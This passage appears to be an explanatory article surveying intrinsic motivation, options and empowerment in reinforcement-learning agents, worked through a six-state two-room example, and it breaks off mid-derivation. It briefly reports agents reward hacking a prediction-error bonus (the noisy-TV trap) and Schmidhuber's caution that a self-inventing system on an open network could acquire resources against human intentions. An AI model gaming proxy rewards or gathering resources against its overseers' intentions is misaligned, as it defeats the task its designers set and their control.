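# Can one principle explain curiosity, task decomposition and goal formation in AI agents?

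## Three abilities and what would count as one explanation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. Most agents work on a task that someone else set and scored. Some also explore when the task doesn't reward it (curiosity), break long tasks into parts (task decomposition) and pursue goals that nobody gave them individually (goal formation). Much of the work on these abilities comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It is still an open question whether a single architectural principle explains all three abilities or whether separate mechanisms merely tend to occur in the same agents.

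ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example that involves all three abilities. It is a collection of small puzzle games for testing agents in environments they have never seen, and the ARC Prize Foundation describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and gets no rules. The only sentence in the system prompt about the aim of the game is "Your goal is to win", so the player has to find out what winning consists of. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, describes how one language model played the games. Astra had to act to learn what its actions did. It turned each game's mechanics into logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so a plan has to reach intermediate conditions before the winning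 one.

Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and up to 99.9% when the test software also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. In March the best model had scored 0.5%. The score for a level is the ratio of a good human player's action count to the model's, squared, so a model that needs ten times as many actions earns 1%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after launch, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is large enough to show that whatever ability the test measures belongs to the model together with its memory.

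There are reasons to suspect that the three abilities have a common cause. In *Intelligent problem-solving as integrated hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues (2022) describe a New Caledonian crow that solved an unfamiliar food puzzle without trial and error. It used a stick to pull a stone out of a tube, then used the stone to work a mechanism that released food. In their interpretation, the crow had learned the parts of this plan earlier, by playing with tools. Conversely, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that an agent that already has subgoals explores better. It can commit to a coherent stretch of behaviour and travel further, whereas an agent that chooses afresh at every step tends to move back and forth near its starting point.

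The systems engineers had built by 2022, however, are some evidence against a single principle. Eppe and colleagues found that researchers had implemented each of the relevant mechanisms separately, and that no architecture combined them. Only 9 of the 50 papers they surveyed used curiosity or diversity as a motive. Combining the mechanisms was difficult partly because they interfered with each other. The upper layer of a hierarchy cannot stabilise until the lower layer has mostly finished learning, and meanwhile a curiosity signal based on prediction error can draw the agent towards noise. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because parts that engineers can build separately may still have a common source in a system that nobody designed part by part.

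### A world with six states

The rival explanations are easier to compare in a small example world. It has two rooms, one containing states 1 to 3 and the other states 4 to 6. Every state borders the other two in its room, and a doorway joins state 3 to state 4. At each step the agent chooses a neighbouring state and always reaches it.

| State | Room | Neighbours | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
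| 1 | left | 2, 3 | a screen showing one of eight pictures at random |
| 2 | left | 1, 3 | a sign telling where the prize is |
| 3 | left | 1, 2, 4 | the left side of the doorway |
| 4 | right | 3, 5, 6 | the right side of the doorway |
| 5 | right | 4, 6 | the prize, with probability ½ |
| 6 | right | 4, 5 | the prize, if it is not in 5 |

A fair coin toss decides where the prize goes before the agent starts. The screen shows a randomly chosen picture each time, with all pictures equally likely and unrelated to anything else. The screen is included because this kind of noise traps some curious agents. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe agents that keep watching random noise in a 3D environment because they can never predict the next frame. The sign, by contrast, is worth reading exactly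 once. The doorway is a bottleneck, meaning that every route between the rooms passes through it. Researchers have used two-room layouts like this since the 1990s to study where an agent should divide a journey.

The six numbers are only positions. A complete description would also include where the prize is and which picture is showing, which makes 6 × 2 × 8 = 96 combinations. The agent sees only part of this, so the setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

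### Rewards, policies and options

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. An action is something the agent can do there; in state 3 the actions are the moves to 1, 2 and 4. A policy, usually written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and "from 1 or 2 go to 3, and from 3 go to 4" is a policy for the left room. After each action a reward arrives, which may be zero. The agent's task is to maximise the discounted return,

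G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect, on average, from there on.

Suppose the prize gives a reward of 1, the agent can collect it once, and γ is 0.9. An agent in state 3 that goes to 4 and then guesses right gets a return of 0.9. If it guesses wrong, it needs one more step and gets 0.81, so the value of state 3 under this policy is the average, 0.855. An agent that first goes back to read the sign reaches the prize on its fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent rewarded only for the prize therefore does better by guessing, at least when a wrong guess adds only one step. If a wrong guess ended the trial, the value of guessing would fall to 0.45 and reading the sign first would be better.

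The prize is an extrinsic reward, a score set by the task or its designer. An intrinsic reward is a score that the agent computes from its own experience, such as how much its predictions have just improved. Aubret and colleagues explain that the two are usually combined in a weighted sum, r = αr_int + βr_ext. With a large enough bonus for learning something new, the agent in state 3 would turn back for the sign. A motive can arise inside an agent and still be extrinsic. Aubret and colleagues classify an animal's hunger this way because it matters for what it signifies, not merely as information.

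A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. A good one gives state 4 a probability of 1 when the agent makes the move from 3 to 4. It gives each of the eight pictures that could appear next on the screen a probability of one eighth, and further training can't improve that prediction.

So far the agent decides at every step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the standard way to let it decide less often. The paper defines an option as a reusable behaviour with three components: an initiation set I of states where it may start, a policy π to follow while it runs, and a termination condition β that gives the probability of stopping in each state. One of the paper's examples is opening a door. The option may start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once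 the door is open. In the six-state world, "leave the left room" is an option with I = {1, 2, 3}, a policy that heads for state 3 and then state 4, and β equal to 1 in state 4 and 0 elsewhere. A single action also fits the definition, as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can use the same rule to choose between single actions and longer options.

Options add nothing to what an agent could achieve with perfect knowledge and unlimited computation. Klissarov and colleagues note that there is always an optimal policy that works in single steps, and that a badly chosen set of options can prevent an agent from reaching it. Their example is a robot that has a ready-made skill for opening doors but meets a door it has to push and jiggle. The benefit of options is speed, since they may reduce hundreds of steps to a handful of decisions, although discovering good options can take more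 effort than solving a single task without them. So reward alone does not explain why an agent should divide its tasks. The explanation must also involve the effort of learning or planning, or tasks still to come.

Skills and goal-conditioned policies are related to options and also come up often. A skill is any behaviour selected by a code that the policy receives, with or without explicit rules for starting and stopping. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), receives a state s and a goal g and acts to reach g. From state 3, the same network moves to 4 and then to 6 if g = 6, but walks to the screen if g = 1.

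### Information in bits

Several candidate principles rest on three quantities from information theory.

- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty: a fair coin has 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47.
- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much one variable reveals about another: a witness who reports a fair coin correctly nine times in ten supplies 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.
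- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], measures how far a distribution p departs from q: a belief about a coin that moves from 50–50 to 90–10 has moved 0.53 bits.

The figure 0.53 recurs because mutual information is the average KL divergence between beliefs after a report and beliefs before it. When the beliefs are the agent's own, that divergence is its information gain. KL divergence depends on direction, unlike an ordinary distance, so moving back from 90–10 to 50–50 gives 0.74 bits rather than 0.53.

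### Four things called a goal

Suppose the agent moves from state 3 to 4 to 6 and an observer says that state 6 was its goal. The observer could be describing any of at least four different facts.

Somebody may have entered 6 as the input to a goal-conditioned policy. The agent then has a target but did not form it, so we would have to explain how whoever or whatever supplied the input chose it. Or the goal may be a reward function that gives a reward in state 6. Reinforcement learning often combines these two senses. Aubret and colleagues define a goal as a target plus a reward function that scores progress towards it, and Klissarov and colleagues add a third term that sets the time scale. But a network may receive a target as input when the reward that trained it measured something slightly different.

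A goal can also be a preference built into a model, as in active inference, a theory with roots in neuroscience. The agent's model contains a distribution over the observations it should expect, and the agent acts to bring them about. An agent that expects to see the prize, for example, goes and finds it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups this approach with intrinsic rewards and goal discovery as ways to reduce an agent's dependence on external standards, and concludes that none has yet produced an agent whose standards arise from its own organisation. In the six-state world, the standard is still external because someone has to write the expectation of a prize into the model.

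In the remaining use, a goal is a representation inside a trained network that steers behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues allow that a single undivided network may hold options or goals implicitly in its parameters, with no component labelled as such. To establish that a representation steers behaviour, researchers have to intervene on it. If a pattern of activity stands for "prize in 6", replacing it with the pattern for "prize in 5" should send the agent to 5, even though the world and the reward are unchanged.

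An agent can have one goal in one of these senses and a different goal in another. An agent trained on a reward for the prize may internally represent "the far room" as its goal, because the prize was always there during training. Nobody would notice the difference until the prize appeared in state 2. Any claim about goal formation therefore has to specify which of the four senses it is about, since an account of how a planner picks its targets may not explain where internal representations come from.

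### Three senses of one principle

"One principle" is also ambiguous. It may mean a shared objective, a single quantity that the agent maximises by exploring, dividing tasks and choosing goals. That claim fails if an agent maximises the quantity and still lacks one of the abilities.

With a shared representation, by contrast, one internal structure serves all three abilities, whatever rewards drive them. A map of the six-state world could show which states the agent has not visited, where the rooms join, and which states it could head for next. The agent could use this map to pursue three unrelated rewards. Damage to the map should then harm exploration, decomposition and goal choice together.

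The abilities have a shared origin if one training pressure produces all of them, though the mechanisms behind them may have nothing in common. A language model that plays unfamiliar games well is a natural candidate for this kind of unity. Researchers could look for evidence of a shared origin by varying the training and checking whether the abilities appear and disappear together. Failing to find a common formula or structure in the finished network would not refute the claim.

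There are many candidate principles. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial and research agenda, reviews half a dozen intrinsic motives and ways of computing them. Broader candidates include better prediction, control over outcomes, limited resources and layered models of the world. Any of these could unify the three abilities in one sense but not in the others.

### A fair test

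A principle that explains all three abilities should predict three things about the agent in the six-state world before anyone watches it: whether it spends its time at the screen or at the sign, where it divides the trip from state 1 to the prize, and which states it comes to treat as goals in themselves. No one may specify any of these answers by hand.

That last condition is easy to break. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a hierarchical agent with no external reward, using 20 intrinsic-motivation algorithms, and compared it with fruit flies. One algorithm, DIAYN, rewards an agent for developing skills that an observer could tell apart, and the policies it produced closely matched how individual flies differ in their exploration. This is a striking result about exploration, but it provides no evidence about where behaviour divides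 into pieces, because the researchers gave the agent a fixed library of ready-made motor controllers to choose from.

Bottleneck methods are a subtler case. Klissarov and colleagues describe them as treating the world as a graph, searching it for narrow places, and rewarding the agent for reaching those places. Such a method would find the doorway between 3 and 4 from the agent's recorded moves alone. But the designer had already decided that narrow places make good subgoals, which is what needs explaining.

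A principle can also pass too easily if it can be adjusted to fit any behaviour. An agent that circles through states 1, 2 and 3 forever maximises reward perfectly if the reward is defined as 1 for every move it makes and 0 for every other move. A reward can be defined this way for any fixed policy. The six-state world allows 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 policies that look at position alone and always make the same move from the same place. A formula that can be adjusted to fit any of them after the fact excludes none, whereas a formula that singles out one with its constants fixed beforehand supplies log₂ 144, or about 7.2, bits of information. Eppe and colleagues report that critics have raised similar objections to the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, calling it overly general and doubting whether any observation could refute it. The same worry applies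 on a smaller scale to the weights α and β in a mixed reward if a researcher picks new ones for every experiment. A flexible formula can still be useful once someone commits to particular preferences and weights, but those commitments then deserve part of the credit for whatever it predicts.

Finally, success on a task shows an ability only if systems without the ability fail. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) sorted all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by the strategies that solve them and found that every one could be solved without intelligent exploration. Comparing an agent with and without exploration can also mislead. On five of the games, the paper's small agent scored 0.53 with an exploration phase and 0 without it, but the version without exploration never made a move because its planner could not start without a hypothesis. With a somewhat larger language model, that version scored 0.26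 by planning alone. Astra's results come from games outside the public set, which the foundation made harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. *ARC-AGI-3* sets a limit of one success in 10,000 for random play on each level, except introductory ones. Luck is thus a poor explanation of Astra's scores, but a test of curiosity also has to rule out strategies less crude than random play.

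## Rewarding an agent for improving its predictions

Prediction is the oldest of the candidate principles. An agent with a world model can compare its predictions with what happens, and a designer can turn that comparison into a reward. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods for doing this, in the early 1990s. Schmidhuber later argued that a single drive, to keep improving a model of one's own experience, accounts for curiosity, creativity and the invention of new tasks. If he is right, at least two of the three abilities share an objective. But researchers have turned "better prediction" into at least six formulas, which lead an agent to explore different places.

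### Six rewards for prediction

The simplest reward is prediction error. If the world model gave the next observation o a probability q(o), the agent receives −log₂ q(o), the surprise of the observation in bits. If the model is a network that outputs a single guess, the reward is instead ‖f(s, a) − s′‖², the squared distance between the guess f(s, a) and the actual next state s′. The reward disappears only where the model can learn to predict perfectly.

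Random network distillation trains a network to predict an artificial target instead of the future. One network, f, keeps its random initial weights and converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers, and the agent's reward is the remaining error, ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖². The target involves no chance because f always gives the same output for the same observation, so the error shrinks as that observation recurs. The reward is therefore highest for unfamiliar observations, whether or not they were unexpected.

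Another approach trains M separate models on the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. The reward is (1/M) Σ ‖μ_k(s, a) − μ̄(s, a)‖², where μ_k is the prediction of model k and μ̄ is the average prediction. The predictions differ when data is scarce and converge as data accumulates, even if outcomes are random, because each model learns to predict the average outcome. Plan2Explore, a system from 2020, combines this reward with a world model. It trains its policy on sequences of states generated by the world model, so the agent can head for a place where the predictions differ without first reaching it by chance.

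Ensemble disagreement is a rough stand-in for information gain. Let w be whatever the agent doesn't know about how the world works, and let D be its data so far. The agent earns its information gain about w, and the amount it can expect from an observation o is

I(w; o | D) = H(o | D) − E_w[H(o | w)]

This is its current uncertainty about the observation minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew w, and the subtraction removes the noise.

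Rewarding learning progress has a similar effect without requiring explicit beliefs about w. The reward is the error of the agent's old predictor minus the error of the updated one. It therefore stops when nothing is left to learn or when the predictor can't learn any more. Some agents use the same quantity to choose which goal to practise.

Compression progress is Schmidhuber's most general version. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, defines the reward as an improvement in the agent's compressor, which in the simplest case is

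r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where h is everything the agent has observed so far and C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs to reproduce it. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can use short codes for events that it expected. Both compressors have to work on the same history, since a longer history would otherwise make the new one look worse. Suppose the agent in the six-state world has read the sign twenty times and stored each reading separately, at 1 bit each. Once the compressor exploits the fact that the sign never changes, it needs only one reading and a rule. The agent then earns 19 bits minus the length of the rule, and it earns them once.

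### The screen and the sign

Suppose the agent knows the layout of the six-state world but has never looked at the screen or the sign, and considers all possible odds for the eight pictures equally likely. It initially assigns each picture a probability of one eighth, so whichever appears first gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise. After a thousand visits, the probabilities are still about one eighth each and the surprise is about 3 bits. An agent that steps back and forth between the screen and a neighbouring state earns about 3 bits on every second step for as long as it runs.

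The information gain is much smaller. Averaged over all possible odds, an agent that knew the odds would still face 2.48 bits of surprise, so the expected gain from the first look at the screen is 3 − 2.48 = 0.52 bits. After n visits, the expected gain from another is roughly (k − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits for k pictures, or about 5/n for eight. It falls to about 0.05 bits by the hundredth visit and 0.005 by the thousandth. Reading the sign gains a full bit, so the agent does that first, then looks at the screen for a while and moves on. Looking in state 5 gains the same bit as reading the sign, because it also reveals where the prize is.

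| Reward | At the screen | At the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 3 bits on every visit, without end | 1 bit, once |
| Error on a random network | shrinks towards zero as f̂ fits the eight pictures | shrinks towards zero after some readings |
| Ensemble disagreement | shrinks towards zero as the models settle on the same average | shrinks towards zero after some readings |
| Information gain | 0.52 bits at first, about 0.05 by the hundredth visit | 1 bit, once |
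| Learning progress | close to zero on average | positive until the predictor has learned the sign |
| Compression progress | close to zero, since no code beats 3 bits a picture | positive until the compressor has captured the repetition |

Whether the intrinsic reward ever stops matters even more when the agent also has a task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an intrinsic reward that persists may bias the trained policy away from the best one, and notes that designers can reduce its weight over time. Suppose each bit of surprise counts as 0.2 of reward, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is in state 3 and knows the prize is in state 6. Shuttling to the screen forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9²) = 3.16. Fetching the prize first and then going to the screen is worth 0.9 + 0.9⁴ × 3.16 = 2.97. So the agent puts off fetching the prize,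 and because the comparison never changes, it never collects it. If the agent is rewarded for information gain instead, at the same weight, a first look at the screen brings only about 0.10, while the detour lowers the value of the prize by 0.17, so the agent fetches the prize first.

### Noisy televisions

Researchers call this trap the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to the earliest curious agents. In 1991, Schmidhuber first used prediction errors directly as rewards, which caused problems in random environments, and in the same year he proposed rewarding decreases in error over time. Raw error became popular again in 2017, when Deepak Pathak and colleagues computed it on features that a network learns while identifying which action the agent took. The features leave out a picture that changes by itself,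 because it doesn't help identify the action. This defence fails if the agent has a remote control for the TV, because the noise then depends on what the agent does.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this problem by adding a noisy TV to a 3D maze. The TV drastically slowed learning, although some agents did learn to reach the reward consistently in long enough runs. The study also found that agents rewarded only for prediction error, with no reward from the game, could play many Atari games. It points out that a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the world can cause the same problem without any true randomness, because anything the model cannot learn to predict keeps producing error.

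Later methods address different parts of the problem. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) gives frames that are close in time similar representations. Random images then converge on their average, which the world model predicts easily. Such a representation could also blur real events that happen quickly. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats the trap as reward hacking. Designers use prediction error as a substitute for the value of information, and the agent exploits the difference. The paper instead uses the error as a potential, so the agent gains reward when the error rises and loses reward when it falls. Watching the TV then brings no lasting gain, because the agent loses the added reward when it looks away.

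*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) directly compares Schmidhuber's two rewards from 1991, one for raw prediction error and one for learning progress. Each cell of a 30 by 30 grid shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The patterns are fixed in one half of the grid and change at random on every visit in the other. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for raw error had a mean prediction error of 7.11 on the fixed half. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07, so the agent had learned nothing about the patterns it could have learned. The agent rewarded for learning progress had an error of 2.94.

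### One drive for discovery and invention

Rewarding compression progress keeps an agent from getting stuck in front of the screen or in a dark room. An agent that sits in a dark room has an extremely compressible history, but its compressor has nothing to improve on, so the agent gets no reward. Schmidhuber concludes that an ideal agent would turn to whatever it can't compress now but soon will. He applies this to people too. A listener tires of a song heard ten times in a row and dislikes one with a wholly unfamiliar rhythm and tonality, but enjoys one with a new regularity they can learn. A physicist who finds the law behind falling apples can store all the records of their falls in less space. On this view, artists and scientists follow the same drive, and a discovery is an unusually large gain in compression.

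The theory makes definite predictions about curiosity once someone fixes the compressor and its learning rule. The argument about art is looser. Schmidhuber supports it with qualitative examples, including two of his own drawings based on simple geometry, and he treats the observer as a parameter of the theory. On this account, a listener prefers Schönberg to pop music because they have a different compressor. Nobody measured that compressor beforehand, so almost any taste would fit the theory. Aubret and colleagues describe their survey as in line with the compression idea, but their formalisation uses separate categories for surprise, novelty and skill learning.

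*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) tests the claim about inventing tasks more concretely. Its method searches for pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the agent's problem solver. It accepts a pair if the old solver fails at the new task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do every task accepted before. The search tries simple pairs first, ordered by how many bits it takes to describe them and how long it takes to find and check them. Making an old solution faster or shorter also counts as a new task. The process repeats without end, and nobody has to supply the tasks.

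In the six-state world, an early task might be "from 3, reach 4". The next could be "from 1, reach 4", which needs one new rule, "from 1 go to 3", and reuses the old solution for the rest. So POWERPLAY produces both goals and a kind of decomposition. The decomposition arises because a change that affects the solutions to many old tasks takes more computation to check, since the system has to test all of them again. The search therefore tends to find changes that affect only a few. *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports this effect in a recurrent network, which split itself into modules and often reused code from skills it had already invented.

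This is the best evidence for Schmidhuber's wider claim, but it also weakens the idea of a single drive, because the modules come from limited time for checking and the ban on forgetting is an extra rule. POWERPLAY also doesn't maximise expected compression progress. Schmidhuber calls it a greedy but practical implementation of the theory, because it takes the first acceptable pair and may pass up large gains later for small ones now. In the six-state world, "from 1, reach 2" is just as simple as "from 3, reach 4" and could come just as early, so POWERPLAY gives the doorway no special status. Schmidhuber also acknowledges that self-made tasks may slow the search for solutions to tasks set from outside, and that the system's behaviour depends on the possible tasks, possible solvers and search method, all of which the designer chooses. He advises against running a general version on an open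 network where it could acquire more resources, because its interests may conflict with human intentions.

### Building options in a playroom

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) directly combined curiosity with options. Its agent lives in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent can move an eye, a hand and a marker. When its eye and hand are both on an object, it can use the object, for instance by flicking the switch or kicking the ball towards the marker. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings, which takes 14 actions from the start.

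The system treats changes in light and sound as salient events. The first time such an event e occurs, the agent creates an option for bringing it about. The option ends whenever e happens. Its initiation set begins with the state just before the event and grows backwards to include states that lead there. The agent also starts learning an option model, which predicts where the option will end when it starts from a given state. Each time the event occurs, the agent earns

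r_int = τ [1 − P(s_{t+1} | s_t)]

where P is the probability that the option model gave to this outcome and τ is a constant. A surprising light is worth nearly τ and a fully expected one nothing. The reward makes the agent repeat the event, repetition improves both the option and its model, and the reward then fades, so the agent moves on.

The agent learned early to switch the light on and off, repeated this many times and then turned to harder events. It kept using the switch after the reward had faded, because light was a step towards music and music was a step towards the monkey's cry. Once it had learned the simpler skills, it learned the harder ones quickly. Chentanez and colleagues also ran a version in which the monkey's cry brought an extrinsic reward. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the agent that also had intrinsic rewards learned this task much more easily than the one that had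 only the extrinsic reward.

This system comes closest of the early ones to combining the three abilities. Curiosity determines what the agent practises, and finished options become parts of longer ones. But the researchers chose the list of salient events, which fixes in advance what the agent can adopt as a goal and where each option ends. They also designed the eye, hand and marker movements and gave the monkey a puzzle whose parts were all on the list. In the six-state world, an agent with "the prize comes into view" on its list would build an option for reaching the prize but none for crossing the doorway, because no listed event happens there. With "a new picture appears" on the list, it would build options for the noise. Chentanez and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected salient events are only one of the simplest sources of interest and can't account for many forms of exploration.

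### What newer curiosity rewards achieve

Work since 2025 has made it clearer which of the rewards lead an agent to seek useful evidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an imaginary machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays dark. If it plays, the display keeps showing random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows. Inspection is better by a strict standard, because an agent that has inspected can simulate everything a playing agent sees, but a playing agent cannot simulate what inspection reveals.

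An agent that maximises prediction error chooses play at every discount factor below 1. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also chooses play whenever it plans over at least 64 steps. An agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection at every discount factor below 1 and over every finite horizon. If it adds up its gains over an infinite future without discounting, the two modes tie at 2 bits, because an agent that watches long enough becomes almost sure of the answer in either mode. Viteri and colleagues prove that such ties between better and worse evidence can't arise when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with nonzero prior probability. They also show that an agent rewarded for compression progress, using a fixed description language in a world with two buttons, can earn the maximum reward and still miss evidence that another policy would collect. It remains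 open whether this also happens when the compressor is given the set of possible worlds.

These results are about perfect maximisers, whereas Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulated agents that learn as they go, in randomly generated worlds of rooms and corridors. Agents that sought surprise tended to settle in rooms where actions had random effects. Across 135 classes of environment, information gain was generally the best reward for finding every state and for building an accurate model, while a reward for rarely visited states spread the agent's time most evenly. The rankings depended on the layout. Seeking rare states was among the best ways to discover every state when the states lay along a corridor, but among the worst when the same number of states branched like a tree. An equal mix of information gain and the reward for rare states came close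 to the best score on every measure, so even curiosity on its own seems to need two quantities.

Larger systems have to approximate information gain, and one difficulty is that they can count the same uncertainty twice. Take an imagined route in the six-state world that goes to the sign and later to state 5. Each stop promises 1 bit if the agent scores it alone, but the two together reveal only 1 bit. Plan2Explore scores each step of an imagined route separately and would credit both. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct this with the chain rule for information,

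I(w; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σ_t I(w; s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}, D)

which credits each step only with what the earlier steps have not already revealed. In practice they start from the ensemble's disagreement at a step, subtract the part that earlier steps explain, add an allowance for noise and take the logarithm.

Joseph and colleagues tested this reward on twelve tasks, including mazes and object manipulation. In three grid-world tasks with a noisy TV, only the new reward and Plan2Explore's still led to a worthwhile number of successes, while successes with random network distillation and four other methods dropped to nearly zero. In one maze without a TV, the new reward led to about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore's. But in another maze without a TV, a method that simply seeks varied states succeeded about twice as often as the new reward, and on the easiest task the correction brought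 no benefit.

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, look further ahead than the next observation. Their method, C-TeC, learns one representation φ of the present state and action and another, ψ, of states that the agent reached later. Training pulls φ and ψ together when the later state really followed and pushes them apart when it came from elsewhere. The agent earns the distance ‖φ(s_t, a_t) − ψ(s_f)‖ to a later state s_f, so it earns most where the present says little about the future. With perfect representations, the expected reward is

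−D(p(s_f | s_t, a_t) ‖ p(s_f))

which rises towards zero as the futures from here come to resemble the agent's experience as a whole. Fresh noise at every step doesn't help to predict later states, so it leaves the reward unchanged.

This reward is higher near the doorway of the six-state world, because both rooms are easy to reach from there. For an agent that wanders at random with a discount factor of 0.9, and with the action left out for simplicity, it is about −0.06 bits in state 3 and −0.14 bits in state 1. In experiments without any task reward, a simulated humanoid trained with this reward learned to escape a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which none of the other methods tested learned to do. In Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, C-TeC agents unlocked more achievements than agents using three other curiosity rewards. Mohamed and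 colleagues suggest that C-TeC does well partly because its reward doesn't fade to zero as the agent covers the world. A lasting reward helps when exploration is the only aim, but when there is a task to complete, it has the same drawback that kept the agent in state 3 from fetching its prize.

### Where to look and where to cut

Rewarding information gain settles one of the three questions about the six-state world, since it leads the agent to read the sign and soon leave the screen. It doesn't determine where to divide the trip to the prize. After one crossing, the agent can predict the step from 3 to 4 perfectly, so going through the doorway again brings no further reward. The chain rule divides the information along a route among its steps, but it gives no reason to end one behaviour and begin another at any of them. C-TeC gives the agent a reason to go to state 3, but even it doesn't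 turn "reach state 4" into a skill that the agent can call on later.

Being worth predicting also doesn't make an outcome worth bringing about. An agent that has read the sign knows that the prize is in 6, but if it seeks only information, it has no reason to go and get the prize. Once it has learned everything about the world, every policy earns zero, so all 144 fixed policies are equally good. The playroom agent kept switching on the light because its designers had made light count and because later events depended on it. To prefer some states over others after it has finished learning, an agent needs a reward for something besides knowledge. One candidate is its power to affect what happens next.

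## Rewarding an agent for control over what happens

An agent can also value a state for what it is able to do from there. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this called empowerment, which is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. For a single step from state s, it is

E(s) = max_{p(a)} I(A; S′ | s) = max_{p(a)} [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

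Engineers know this quantity as channel capacity, the most information a sender can get through a noisy line. Here the agent sends a message by choosing action A and receives it one step later as the new state S′. The first entropy is high if the agent's actions can lead to many different states. The second is high if the same action can have several outcomes, so random outcomes lower empowerment. Because the maximum covers every way of choosing actions, empowerment depends on the state and the world but not on the agent's current policy.

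Every move in the six-state world succeeds, so the second entropy is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of neighbours. If only location counts, empowerment is 1 bit in states 1, 2, 5 and 6 and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in states 3 and 4. If every move from state 3 led to a random neighbour, empowerment there would be zero. The pictures on the screen add nothing, because they don't depend on what the agent does. An agent rewarded with the empowerment of each state it enters therefore goes to the doorway and steps back and forth between states 3 and 4, with no reason to read the sign. Prediction error would have kept it at the screen.

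This seems to begin to explain task decomposition, because the agent favours the states where a person would divide the trip. But the result depends on how many steps ahead the agent counts.

| Steps ahead | States 1, 2, 5 and 6 | States 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 3 | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits |

The agent can reach any of the six states from anywhere within three moves, so the doorway loses its advantage. That advantage also depends on the layout. On an ordinary grid, an agent in the middle of a room can step in four directions, so it has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits. In a doorway, two of the four moves hit the wall and leave the agent where it is, so it has only three possible outcomes, or 1.58 bits. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore prefer the middle of the room.

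### Estimating control

Calculating empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, keeps adjusting the action probabilities until the mutual information stops rising. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that the algorithm has to solve each state separately. An agent can calculate a state's value from the values of neighbouring states, but it can't calculate empowerment over several steps this way. With four actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, action sequences to consider.

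Learning agents therefore use an estimate, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* derives in a few lines. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how well someone who sees the outcome could work out the action:

I_π(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s) = E[log₂ p(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)]

The agent knows its own policy π but not the true probability p(a | s, s′), so it trains an inverse model, q(a | s, s′), to guess the action from the states before and after it. Replacing p with q can only lower the average, because the difference between the two versions is a KL divergence, which is never negative. So

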